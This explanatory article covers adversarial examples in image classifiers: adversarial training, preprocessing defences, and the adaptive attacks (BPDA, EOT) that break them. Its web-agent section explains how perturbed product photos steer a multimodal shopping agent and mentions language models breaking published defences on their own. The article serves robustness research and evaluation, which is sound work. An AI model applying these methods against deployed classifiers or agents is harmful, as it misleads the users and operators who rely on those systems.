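# Preprocessing and adversarial training in image classifiers: robustness apart and combined

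## What are natural training, adversarial training and preprocessing?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. A naturally trained classifier is trained only on ordinary images. It does well on new ordinary images but is easy to fool. Anyone who can compute how the network's output responds to each pixel can change the label by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) named such images adversarial examples.

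Adversarial training and preprocessing are two ways to resist them. Adversarial training changes the classifier: the developer attacks the training images afresh throughout training and teaches the network the right labels for the attacked versions. Preprocessing leaves the classifier alone and alters every incoming image, in the hope of wiping out whatever an attacker added. A system can also use both. (Detectors, which *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts as a third kind of defence, flag suspicious images but do not recover the right label, which is little help to a car that has to read a road sign.)

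The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They moved its colour values up or down by 0.007, each in the direction that increased the network's error, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. In the network's units, 0.007 is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

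In their explanation, part of a network computes a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by ε × m × n. Each input changes by only ε, but the effect on the sum grows with the number of inputs, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its contributions mostly cancel.

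### Norms, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

An attack needs a limit, because otherwise the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. The change δ to an image x is a list of numbers, one per pixel and colour channel. Most papers measure its size with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one number, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²). The attack budget ε is the largest size allowed, so the attacker may use any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

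The L-infinity norm lets an attacker change every pixel by up to ε at once, whereas the L2 norm limits the combined size of all the changes. In a small colour image with 3,072 values, an L2 limit of 0.5 allows the attacker to change one value by half its full range, or all of them by about 0.009 of that range.

Papers state perturbation budgets in different units, which causes confusion. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but most papers rescale it to the range from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, and some papers write it as "8". A budget of 0.3, which is common for handwritten digits, is about 76 of the 255 grey levels. Robustness figures measured at different budgets are not directly comparable.

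Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every change within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, so researchers run an attack and count the images the classifier still gets right. This gives only an upper estimate, since a better attack might cause more errors. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which someone has proved that no change within the budget makes the classifier wrong, and it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. The RobustBench public leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning, for the upper estimate.

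### From natural to adversarial training

Let θ stand for the network's weights and L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer on image x departs from the true label y. Natural training looks for the weights with the smallest average loss:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, puts an attacker inside the average:

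min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the most damaging change the budget allows, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. If the loss at the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted change to that image can fool the network.

That maximum is hard to find. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single step, computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moving every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. They trained a digit classifier on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, and its error on such attacks, at ε = 0.25, fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more, so the improvement depended on the attack and not just on disturbing the pixels. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained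 with the one-step attack overfit to the narrow set of images it produces and had no resistance to an attacker who took several steps.

Their remedy was projected gradient descent, or PGD. For each training image it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Its sign tells, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening raises the loss.
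3. Move every pixel a small step α in that direction.
4. Where the total change to a pixel now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the weights on the resulting image with its true label.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

For digits, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack for 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. For small colour photographs, they used 7 steps of 2 grey levels within a budget of 8. The attack has to run again each time an image is used in training, because the weights have changed and the perturbation found earlier may no longer fool the model.

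PGD might miss the true maximum. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched, without outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, but the researchers acknowledged that it cannot rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss. A weight update at the point PGD finds might also fail to reduce the min-max objective. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, guarantees that the update points the right way if the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the evidence that the updates work comes from experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

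In 2017, their digit classifier reached 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack they ran. On colour photographs the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%, while natural training of the same architecture gave 95.2% clean accuracy. The best RobustBench entry listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy on the same photographs at the same budget.

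In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) report that adversarial training takes around nine times as much computation as ordinary training. It also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel found that robust classifiers' clean accuracy on the small photographs was on average 7.6 percentage points lower than that of naturally trained classifiers with the same or a similar architecture.

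### Preprocessors

A preprocessor is a function T that takes an image and returns another. Combined with a base classifier F, it gives a system that computes F(T(x)). The system is robust at x if F(T(z)) equals the true label for every image z within ε of x. The budget ε limits how much the attacker can change the image before T runs, but this definition sets no limit on the distance between T(z) and T(x).

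The simplest family rounds pixel values. With k evenly spaced values allowed on the scale from 0 to 1, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

T(x) = ⌊(k − 1)x + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1)

for each pixel. At k = 8, grey levels 92 and 100 both become 109, and an attacker who moved a pixel from one to the other has achieved nothing. Pixel discretization is the general version, in which the allowed values, or codewords, need not be evenly spaced and may come from the data. Dithering is a relative: it rounds each pixel and passes the rounding error on to neighbours not yet processed, so that local average brightness survives.

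JPEG compression describes an image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns and stores the fine ones only roughly, which may discard part of the attack. Smoothing replaces each pixel with an average or median of its neighbourhood. A bilateral filter is a smoother that gives most weight to neighbours of similar colour, which keeps edges sharp. These are standard tools, and Ding, Wang and Jin (2019) included JPEG, bit reduction and several smoothers in *advertorch v0.1*, a software library for robustness research.

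Other preprocessors resize the image by a random amount and pad the border, or add random noise, so the attacker cannot know exactly which image the classifier will receive.

The most elaborate preprocessors are neural networks. A learned denoiser is trained to turn an altered image back into a clean one, though an attacker can target the denoiser too. A generative purifier uses a model of what ordinary images look like. Today this is usually a diffusion model, which can add enough noise to hide the attacker's pattern and then remove the noise step by step.

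The difficult choice in preprocessing is how much of the image to destroy. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) tested a range of preprocessors in front of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, against attacks with an L-infinity budget of 3/255. The table gives some of their classification accuracies on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. SIA is an attack that optimizes its perturbations to survive changes such as resizing, flipping and added noise.

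| Preprocessor | No attack | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| JPEG compression | 94.6% | 52.7% | 2.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% |
| Diffusion, high noise | 80.6% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Dithering to 3 levels, then blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% |

JPEG barely reduces clean accuracy and barely weakens SIA. Heavy diffusion removes almost all of the attack's effect but lowers clean accuracy by 14 points. None of these attacks accounted for the preprocessor, so the table shows only how well each preprocessor resists an oblivious attack. An adaptive attack targets F(T(x)) as a whole. Where T blocks gradients or acts at random, the attacker can use BPDA and EOT, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) applied to such defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

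People keep proposing preprocessors because they are practical. Rounding or blurring an image takes very little computation. The defender doesn't have to retrain the classifier or have access to its weights, and can quickly swap one preprocessor for another. Belousov and colleagues point out that this matters more now that many applications share one large frozen network, where adversarial training is hardly practical. Neural preprocessors, however, add a good deal of computation for every image classified.

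### The test beds and the six settings

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of labelled images.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Customary budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28 × 28, greyscale | 10 | L-infinity 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, 32 × 32, colour | 10 | L-infinity 8/255; L2 0.5 |
| ImageNet | Photographs, often scaled to about 224 × 224, colour | 1,000 in the usual version | L-infinity 4/255 |

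The MNIST budget is much larger than the others. It is tolerable because the images are essentially black ink on white or the reverse, and a person can still read a digit whose pixels have all shifted by 0.3. But as Mądry and colleagues remark, an attacker allowed more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey. ImageNet is the hardest of the three, and its budget has not changed. The four main models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were still adversarially trained at 4/255, with only three PGD steps per image. The best ImageNet entry in Bunzel's list has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy.

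Many preprocessors have no comparable ranking. Croce and colleagues exclude from RobustBench any classifier that has zero gradients, gives random outputs, or runs an optimization loop on each image, because standard attacks can fail against these classifiers even when the defence is weak. This excludes rounding, which makes gradients zero, and random resizing, which makes outputs random. Robustness figures for such preprocessors therefore come mostly from attacks that individual research groups chose, and some groups try harder than others to break the defence.

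To find out what a preprocessor contributes, one needs more than a before-and-after figure. Chen and colleagues laid out six settings, which cross the two kinds of training with three ways of treating the preprocessor:

| | Natural training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No preprocessor | The undefended baseline | Adversarial training alone |
| Preprocessor added afterwards | Preprocessing alone | Both defences, fitted separately |
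| Classifier retrained on preprocessed images | Preprocessing with a classifier used to its output | Both defences, fitted to each other |

A paper that reports only the left-hand column can show a large gain for its preprocessor and leave open whether adversarial training would have done better by itself, or whether the preprocessor adds anything on top. The bottom row matters because a base classifier may stumble over rounded or blurred images simply for want of practice. Retraining removes that handicap. In the bottom right-hand cell the attack used during training has to pass through the preprocessor as well, so the objective becomes

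min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, T(x + δ), y) ]

Stalder and colleagues study this combination. Their preprocessor adds Gaussian noise and then applies bilateral filters, during both training and use.

Chen and colleagues ran all six settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but did not retrain on ImageNet. Their main CIFAR-10 comparisons allowed the attacker 2 grey levels against naturally trained classifiers and 8 against adversarially trained ones, so those results can only be safely compared between classifiers trained the same way.

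## How is a classifier behind a preprocessor attacked?

An attacker targeting a bare classifier follows the gradient of its loss back to the pixels. With a preprocessor T in front, the gradient must also pass through T, and many preprocessors block or scramble it. The attacker can ignore T, learn about the system from its outputs, or attack through T. Results depend so heavily on this choice that the same preprocessor can score 97% in one test and 0% in another.

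### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attack targets only the classifier F, while an adaptive white-box attack targets the whole system with full knowledge of both F and the preprocessor T. If T acts at random, the attacker knows the probability of each choice but not which one the system will make. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) makes a similar distinction for detectors, comparing attackers who are unaware of the detector, attackers who know everything about it, and attackers who know how it was trained but don't have the trained detector.

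The terms for attackers between these extremes are used more loosely. Chen and colleagues call an attacker grey-box if it knows F but is unaware of T, so a grey-box attack on F is oblivious. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) uses the word in the same way. A black-box attacker sees only the system's answers, or builds a separate model to find images that might also fool the target. Athalye and colleagues consider these labels so overloaded that they advise listing what the attacker has instead: the architecture, the weights, the training method and data, the random choices, and the ability to send queries. They argue that a defence should at least assume an attacker who knows the architecture and training method and can send queries.

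An attacker who does not know about T can still account for it, because T affects the system's outputs. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) describes one such attack. The attacker adds random noise of several strengths to the target images, submits them, and records the system's raw score for each class. The attacker then trains a substitute network to reproduce those scores, runs an ordinary gradient attack on the substitute, and tests the resulting images on the real system. This worked on MNIST against a defence that randomly blanks parts of the input, even though the attacker knew nothing about the defence. It also found adversarial images that two standard black-box attacks could not. Keeping a preprocessor secret therefore gives limited protection if the system reveals its scores.

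### Why an oblivious test flatters a preprocessor

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tests one preprocessor against attackers with increasing knowledge. The preprocessor enlarges a 299-pixel-wide ImageNet photograph to a random width of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a black 331-pixel canvas. Each of the 12,528 possible combinations of size and position is called a pattern. The table gives the accuracy of Inception-v3, a naturally trained network, on photographs that it classifies correctly without an attack. The one-step attack may change each pixel by up to 10 grey levels. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches over many steps for the smallest L2 change that causes an error.

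| Preprocessor in use? | What the attacker targeted | One-step attack | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Bare classifier | 33.0% | 0% |
| Yes | Bare classifier | 52.4% | 96.9% |
| Yes | Classifier with one fixed pattern | 51.8% | 97.4% |
| Yes | Classifier with 21 fixed patterns | 32.8% | 62.9% |

Going by the second row, random resizing almost solves the problem. Xie and colleagues explain that iterative attacks overfit to the network they target, so slightly shifting or rescaling the image spoils the perturbation. The Carlini-Wagner attack is especially fragile because it seeks the smallest change that works, which tends to leave the image only just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

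An oblivious test overstates a preprocessor's benefit more when the classifier behind it was trained naturally. Such a classifier often scores close to zero under an iterative attack, so every image on which the preprocessor disturbs the perturbation counts as a gain. The preprocessor has less room to improve accuracy when the base classifier already resists the attack. Xie and colleagues also tested a network adversarially trained on one-step attacks. Its accuracy under the one-step attack was 90.2% without the preprocessor and 94.3% with it.

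Competitions can have the same flaw. A 2017 contest scored each defence on images from 156 attacks, none of them designed against that defence. Xie and colleagues entered their preprocessor, combined with that adversarially trained network, and came second of 107 teams with a score of 0.924. Adversarial training alone scored 0.773 and came 56th.

### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

A preprocessor can also defeat an ordinary white-box attack if it leaves the attacker without a usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients and describe three forms.

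Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Rounding is the simplest example. Its output stays constant as the input changes, then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. PGD multiplies by that zero and never changes the pixel. Stochastic gradients come from random preprocessors, where a gradient computed for one random choice may be a poor guide to the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a purifier runs a network many times in a row, because the derivative of the whole chain is a product of many factors and can become extremely small or large.

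Guo and colleagues wrote that a strong preprocessor should be non-differentiable and random, and they dismissed median filtering because an attacker can compute gradients through it. But an obfuscated gradient only hides the direction in which to search for adversarial images, which may still exist.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack has lost its way:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
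- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger attack budget does not produce more errors.

Each of these should be impossible for a well-functioning white-box attack.

### BPDA, worked on one pixel

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA, deals with shattered gradients by using the real preprocessor to compute the loss and a smooth stand-in, g, to compute the gradient. Each step of the attack goes like this:

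1. Run the current image x through the real T, and the result u = T(x) through F. Compute the loss.
2. Work back through F to find how the loss changes with u.
3. Continue back to the pixels using the derivative of g in place of the derivative of T.
4. Take a PGD step on x.

In symbols, with J for the matrix of derivatives of g,

∇ₓ L(F(T(x)), y) ≈ J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(F(u), y), at u = T(x)

The simplest stand-in is the identity, g(x) = x, whose derivative is 1. It suits any preprocessor whose output resembles its input. Most preprocessors fit this description, because clean accuracy would suffer otherwise.

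Suppose a preprocessor rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, and the loss would rise if a certain pixel were brighter at the classifier's input. The pixel's original value is 0.48, which rounds to 0, and the true derivative of the rounding there is zero. An attack that uses the identity function as a stand-in for the rounding's derivative passes the classifier's gradient back unchanged, so it increases the pixel's value. A step of 0.03 takes the pixel to 0.51, which rounds to 1. The step uses 0.03 of the attacker's budget but changes the classifier's input by 1, the full range from black to white.

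Chen and colleagues use a smoother stand-in, a weighted average of the codewords c₁, …, cₖ in which nearer codewords count for more:

g(x) = Σ cₜ e^(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σ e^(−α|x − cₜ|)

For the codewords 0 and 1 this simplifies to

g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(1 − 2x))), with slope 2α · g(x) · (1 − g(x))

With α = 10, the setting used for MNIST, g(0.48) is about 0.40 and the slope there is about 4.8, while at x = 0.10 the slope is only about 0.007. The smooth stand-in therefore gives more weight to pixels close to a rounding threshold, where a small push changes the code, whereas the identity weights all pixels equally. This weighting changes the direction of a PGD step under an L2 budget, where the attacker has to divide the change among pixels, but not under an L-infinity budget, where PGD uses only the gradient's sign. A very large α would make g almost identical to T and bring back the zero gradients.

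BPDA has to use the real T in the forward pass and the stand-in only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both, the attack was sometimes many times weaker and sometimes failed completely. The approximate gradient makes each step slightly inaccurate, so BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

### EOT

Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, deals with randomness. Write Tᵣ for the preprocessor when its random choice is r. The attacker looks for a change that raises the average loss over all choices:

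max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of E over r [ L(F(Tᵣ(x + δ)), y) ]

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker draws m random choices, computes a gradient for each, and averages them:

∇ₓ E over r [ L(F(Tᵣ(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(F(Tᵣⱼ(x)), y)

The attacker then takes a standard PGD step and makes m new draws for the next step. If Tᵣ also rounds or otherwise makes gradients unusable, the attacker uses BPDA to approximate each gradient in the average.

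Xie and colleagues judged it "computationally impossible" to attack all 12,528 of their patterns at once. EOT instead draws 30 new patterns at each of 1,000 steps, which covers the distribution well enough. The earlier attack used 21 fixed patterns and overfitted to them. EOT reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the system misclassified the image ten times out of ten. Their budget of about 8 grey levels was also smaller than the 10 that Xie and colleagues allowed the one-step attack.

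### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The table shows all seven except thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. The L2 budgets are root-mean-square changes per pixel.

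| Defence | Dataset | Attack budget | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | ImageNet | L2, 0.005 | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | ImageNet | L-infinity, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | L2, 0.005 | 70% to over 95%, depending on the model | 55% |
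| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | One-step attacks only | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | The adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |

The last two are not preprocessors. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off units inside the network, and local intrinsic dimensionality is a measure for detecting suspicious images, which its developers did not intend as a defence. The original tests used different attacks and sometimes different budgets, so the drops are not comparable.

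Guo and colleagues had tried five transformations:

- cropping 30 random pieces of the image and averaging the classifier's answers;
- reducing each colour channel to 3 bits;
- JPEG compression;
- total variance minimization, which randomly discards half the pixels and rebuilds the simplest image that fits the rest;
- quilting, which replaces each small patch with a similar one from a database of a million clean patches.

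Against oblivious attacks on a naturally trained network, cropping gave 40 to 60% accuracy, and total variance minimisation and image quilting gave 30 to 40%, out of a possible 76%. Retraining the network on transformed images raised these figures. Athalye and colleagues then attacked cropping with EOT, bit reduction and JPEG with BPDA using the identity, and total variance minimisation and quilting with both methods together. Accuracy fell to 0% even for the strongest defence, at the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. The attack also made the system output a wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder than causing an arbitrary error. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that the defence may be stronger against an attacker who lacks full details of the quilting process.

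The other two preprocessors in the table are early generative purifiers. PixelDefend searches near the input for an image that a generative model considers more probable. Its developers thought that an attack through this long search would take too much computation and run into vanishing gradients, but BPDA skipped the search on the backward pass.

Attacks only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a digit with the closest image that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues first looked for adversarial images among the generator's outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. They found one every time, with an average change only 1.46 times as large as the undefended classifier required. But the actual Defense-GAN searches imperfectly, and it changed these images enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45%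 of the time. The remaining robustness therefore came from the defence's inaccurate search, not from the principle behind it.

The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.031, and a variant that takes less computation kept 15% against perturbations of up to 0.015. The new attacks could not reduce either defence's accuracy below what its developers had claimed.

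### Are the special methods always necessary?

After 2018, researchers often assumed that an attacker needs EOT, rather than ordinary PGD, to break a random defence. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested this by repeating five successful EOT attacks without EOT, using a single random draw per step.

| Defence | With EOT: steps × draws | Success | Without EOT: steps | Success |
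|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all, which keeps only a layer's largest values | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| A statistical test for adversarial images | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

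Without EOT, three of the attacks needed smaller steps, and two of those three also needed many more steps. None of the attacks needed more gradient computations in total, and against random resizing, 200 without EOT worked as well as 30,000 with it. This is because the preprocessor makes a new random choice at every PGD step. If the steps are small, the errors from these choices largely cancel over the run, so the attack averages over the randomness even without EOT.

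EOT helps when there is enough randomness. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the full pixel range, and gave each attack 1,000 gradient computations to force a chosen wrong label. PGD succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps and 10 noise draws per step, compared with 34.8% with 1,000 steps and one draw per step. That much noise ruins an ordinary classifier's accuracy unless the classifier is retrained to handle it, and they prove for a simple model that such retraining removes the robustness the noise provided.

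They think random preprocessing can still be useful against an attacker who knows little about the transformations and can send only a few queries, because the noise makes it hard to tell whether a change to the image has helped the attack. But an attacker may be able to use the system's answers to work out what the preprocessor does, then compute the averages offline.

A test can be unreliable even when it uses an adaptive attack. By 2020 nearly all new defences were tested with one, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still defeated or substantially weakened all thirteen recent defences they examined, using only known techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for another defence. They advise including the preprocessor in the attack wherever possible and starting with simple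 gradient descent on a well-chosen loss.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked language models to break published defences on their own, and the better of two systems defeated 21% of them. The share is probably higher now, because language models have improved a great deal since then. The result weakens another claim by Tramèr and colleagues, that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each has to fit its defence.

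### Web agents in 2026

The same mistake is still easy to make with newer systems. A web agent is a program that looks at a web page and acts on it, usually using a model that handles both images and text. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a web agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B in a mock web shop. Each page showed five products, and the agent was asked to pick a named one. The attacker could alter the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Changes of this size are visible to a person, but human annotators could still recognize the products.

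JPEG compression at quality 60 reduced the agent's accuracy on clean pages by only 3 points. Under attacks that did not account for this defence, the agent chose correctly on 40.0% of 60 pages. Continuing the attack for 60 steps through the compression, using BPDA, reduced accuracy to 8.3% (5 of 60 pages). With random noise as the preprocessor, an EOT attack with two draws per step reduced accuracy from 39.6% to 12.1%. Sixty pages is a small sample, but the 95% intervals for the two kinds of attack do not overlap for either preprocessor. The strongest diffusion purifiers were more robust to the same kind of attack, although most of them also lost accuracy.

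An adaptive attack does not always remove all of a preprocessor's benefit. Lin and colleagues tested this on their web shop from *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), where JPEG at quality 75 had cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%. Optimizing the attack through JPEG raised the rate to 53.3%, so compression still helped, but much less than the oblivious test had suggested. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), JPEG, blur and moderate noise all left the attack's success rate above 75%. Stronger noise reduced it to 45.7%, but the agent's accuracy on clean pages was then only 58.5%.

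## Why does preprocessing help so much on MNIST?

Adaptive attacks defeated most of the preprocessing defenses from 2017 and 2018, but a very simple one has held up on handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. They then attacked the whole system for 100 steps with a perturbation budget of 0.3, using BPDA to approximate gradients through the rounding. The table gives robust accuracy in their six settings.

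| | Natural training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No preprocessor | 0% | 92.72% |
| Rounding added afterwards | 75.39% | 97.32% |
| Classifier retrained on rounded images | 80.91% | 92.89% |

Rounding lowers clean accuracy only slightly. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Data-Specific Discretization*, an earlier version of the same paper, the naturally trained classifier's accuracy drops from 99.17% to 98.81%. Rounding also helps the adversarially trained classifier, which already resisted the attack well, reducing its error rate under attack from 7.28% to 2.68%. Retraining this classifier on rounded images removes nearly all of the improvement.

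A stronger attack would probably lower these figures. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit classifier lost about 4 points of accuracy when the attack grew from 40 PGD steps to 100 steps repeated from 20 random starting points. Too few steps and restarts cannot explain a gain of 75 points, but random resizing once seemed to give an even larger gain on ImageNet, and EOT removed all of it. The gain from rounding on MNIST is more believable because we can work out how rounding affects an attack.

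### Only grey pixels can flip

An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε can flip the rounded value of a pixel with value x only if |x − 0.5| ≤ ε. Every other pixel reaches the classifier as if there were no attack. Most MNIST pixels are background or solid ink. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82% are near 0 and 8% are near 1. The rest are mostly the grey edges of pen strokes.

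A larger budget makes more of those greys vulnerable. At ε = 0.1 the vulnerable band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, or grey levels 102 to 153. At ε = 0.3 it runs from 0.2 to 0.8, or 51 to 204, and covers most of the stroke edges. Chen and colleagues find that about 47 of the 784 pixels can flip in the median image, which is consistent with the larger budget. The attacker can flip any combination of these pixels, which gives 2⁴⁷ possible images, or about 140 trillion.

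Each flip is also a big change, from black to white or back, so rounding replaces a small change to almost every pixel with a big change to about 6% of them. The weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much this weakens the attack. If the weights have average size m, shifting 784 inputs by 0.3 moves the sum by about 235m, while flipping 47 inputs moves it by 47m. Both figures are too high because a black pixel can't get any darker, but this affects them about equally. Without rounding, an attacker could move the sum by 47m just by shifting every pixel by 0.06.

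That is close to the point where ordinary digit classifiers begin to fail. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* that the median image needed a shift of 0.08 to fool a naturally trained network. The comparison is crude, since a network is not one weighted sum, but it suggests why a naturally trained classifier with rounded inputs still classifies many attacked images correctly and fails on a good number of others.

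The same kind of reasoning shows that one reported MNIST result cannot be right. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, so a deterministic classifier gives them all the same label and is right at most about one time in nine. Yet *Blind Pre-Processing* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2018) reports 95.52% accuracy at this budget for a naturally trained classifier. It also reports a rise from 0% to 98.29% at ε = 0.3, well above what Chen and colleagues found. The preprocessor squashes and normalizes the pixel values, then rounds them to 15 levels. But Rakin and colleagues hid it from the attacker, so these figures are weak evidence of robust accuracy.

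### Well-separated codewords

Chen and colleagues put the argument in a general form, using an idealized model of how images arise. There are k true codewords, any two of which lie at least a distance Γ apart. A "skeleton" image u has one of these codewords at each pixel, all equally likely. The actual image x adds noise ζ to each pixel, with large noise less likely than small:

x[i] = u[i] + ζ, where ‖ζ‖ ≤ Γ/8 and Pr[‖ζ‖ = t] = α · exp(−t²/σ²)

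The defender sees only the noisy images and has to estimate the codewords. The method is to take the most common pixel value as a codeword, discard all pixels within a distance r of it, and repeat until there are k codewords. Given enough training pixels, each codeword found this way lies within a distance ν of a true one, where

ν = σ · √( log( 1 / (1/k − 2γ/α) ) )

Here γ is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of training pixels grows. With unlimited data, ν would be σ√(log k), so noisier pixels and larger codebooks both make the estimate worse.

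The proposition assumes that Γ > 16ν and r = 2ν. For any budget ε ≤ 5ν, it then holds with high probability over the training data that

Pr[ F(T(z)) = y for every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε ] ≥ min over G of Pr[ F(G(u)) = y ]

G is any function that replaces each true codeword in a skeleton with a value at most ν away. The system is at least as accurate under attack as the base classifier is on skeleton images with codewords altered in this way. Preprocessing therefore reduces an attack budget of 5ν to a disturbance of at most ν in the codewords.

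The proof works by adding distances. In units of Γ/16, the noise moves a pixel by at most 2, the attack moves it by less than 5, and the estimated codeword is less than 1 away from the true one. The total is less than 8, or half of Γ. The pixel is therefore still closer to its own codeword than to any other, so T returns the same codeword as it would without the attack. The base classifier still has to withstand the remaining disturbance, which comes from the defender's imperfect codebook.

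For MNIST the codewords are 0 and 1, so Γ = 1. This allows ν to be almost 0.0625 and the budget almost 0.3125, just enough to include 0.3. But the model also limits the noise to 0.125, and the grey edges of pen strokes are much further than that from both black and white. The proposition therefore covers the great majority of MNIST pixels but not the ones that flip.

Rounding removes the attack from most of the image, but the base classifier still has to handle those flips, which is why the choice of classifier matters so much even after rounding. A naturally trained classifier has not been trained on such disturbances and fails on about a quarter of the images. An adversarially trained one has been trained to withstand shifts of up to 0.3 in every pixel, and it handles a few dozen flips much better.

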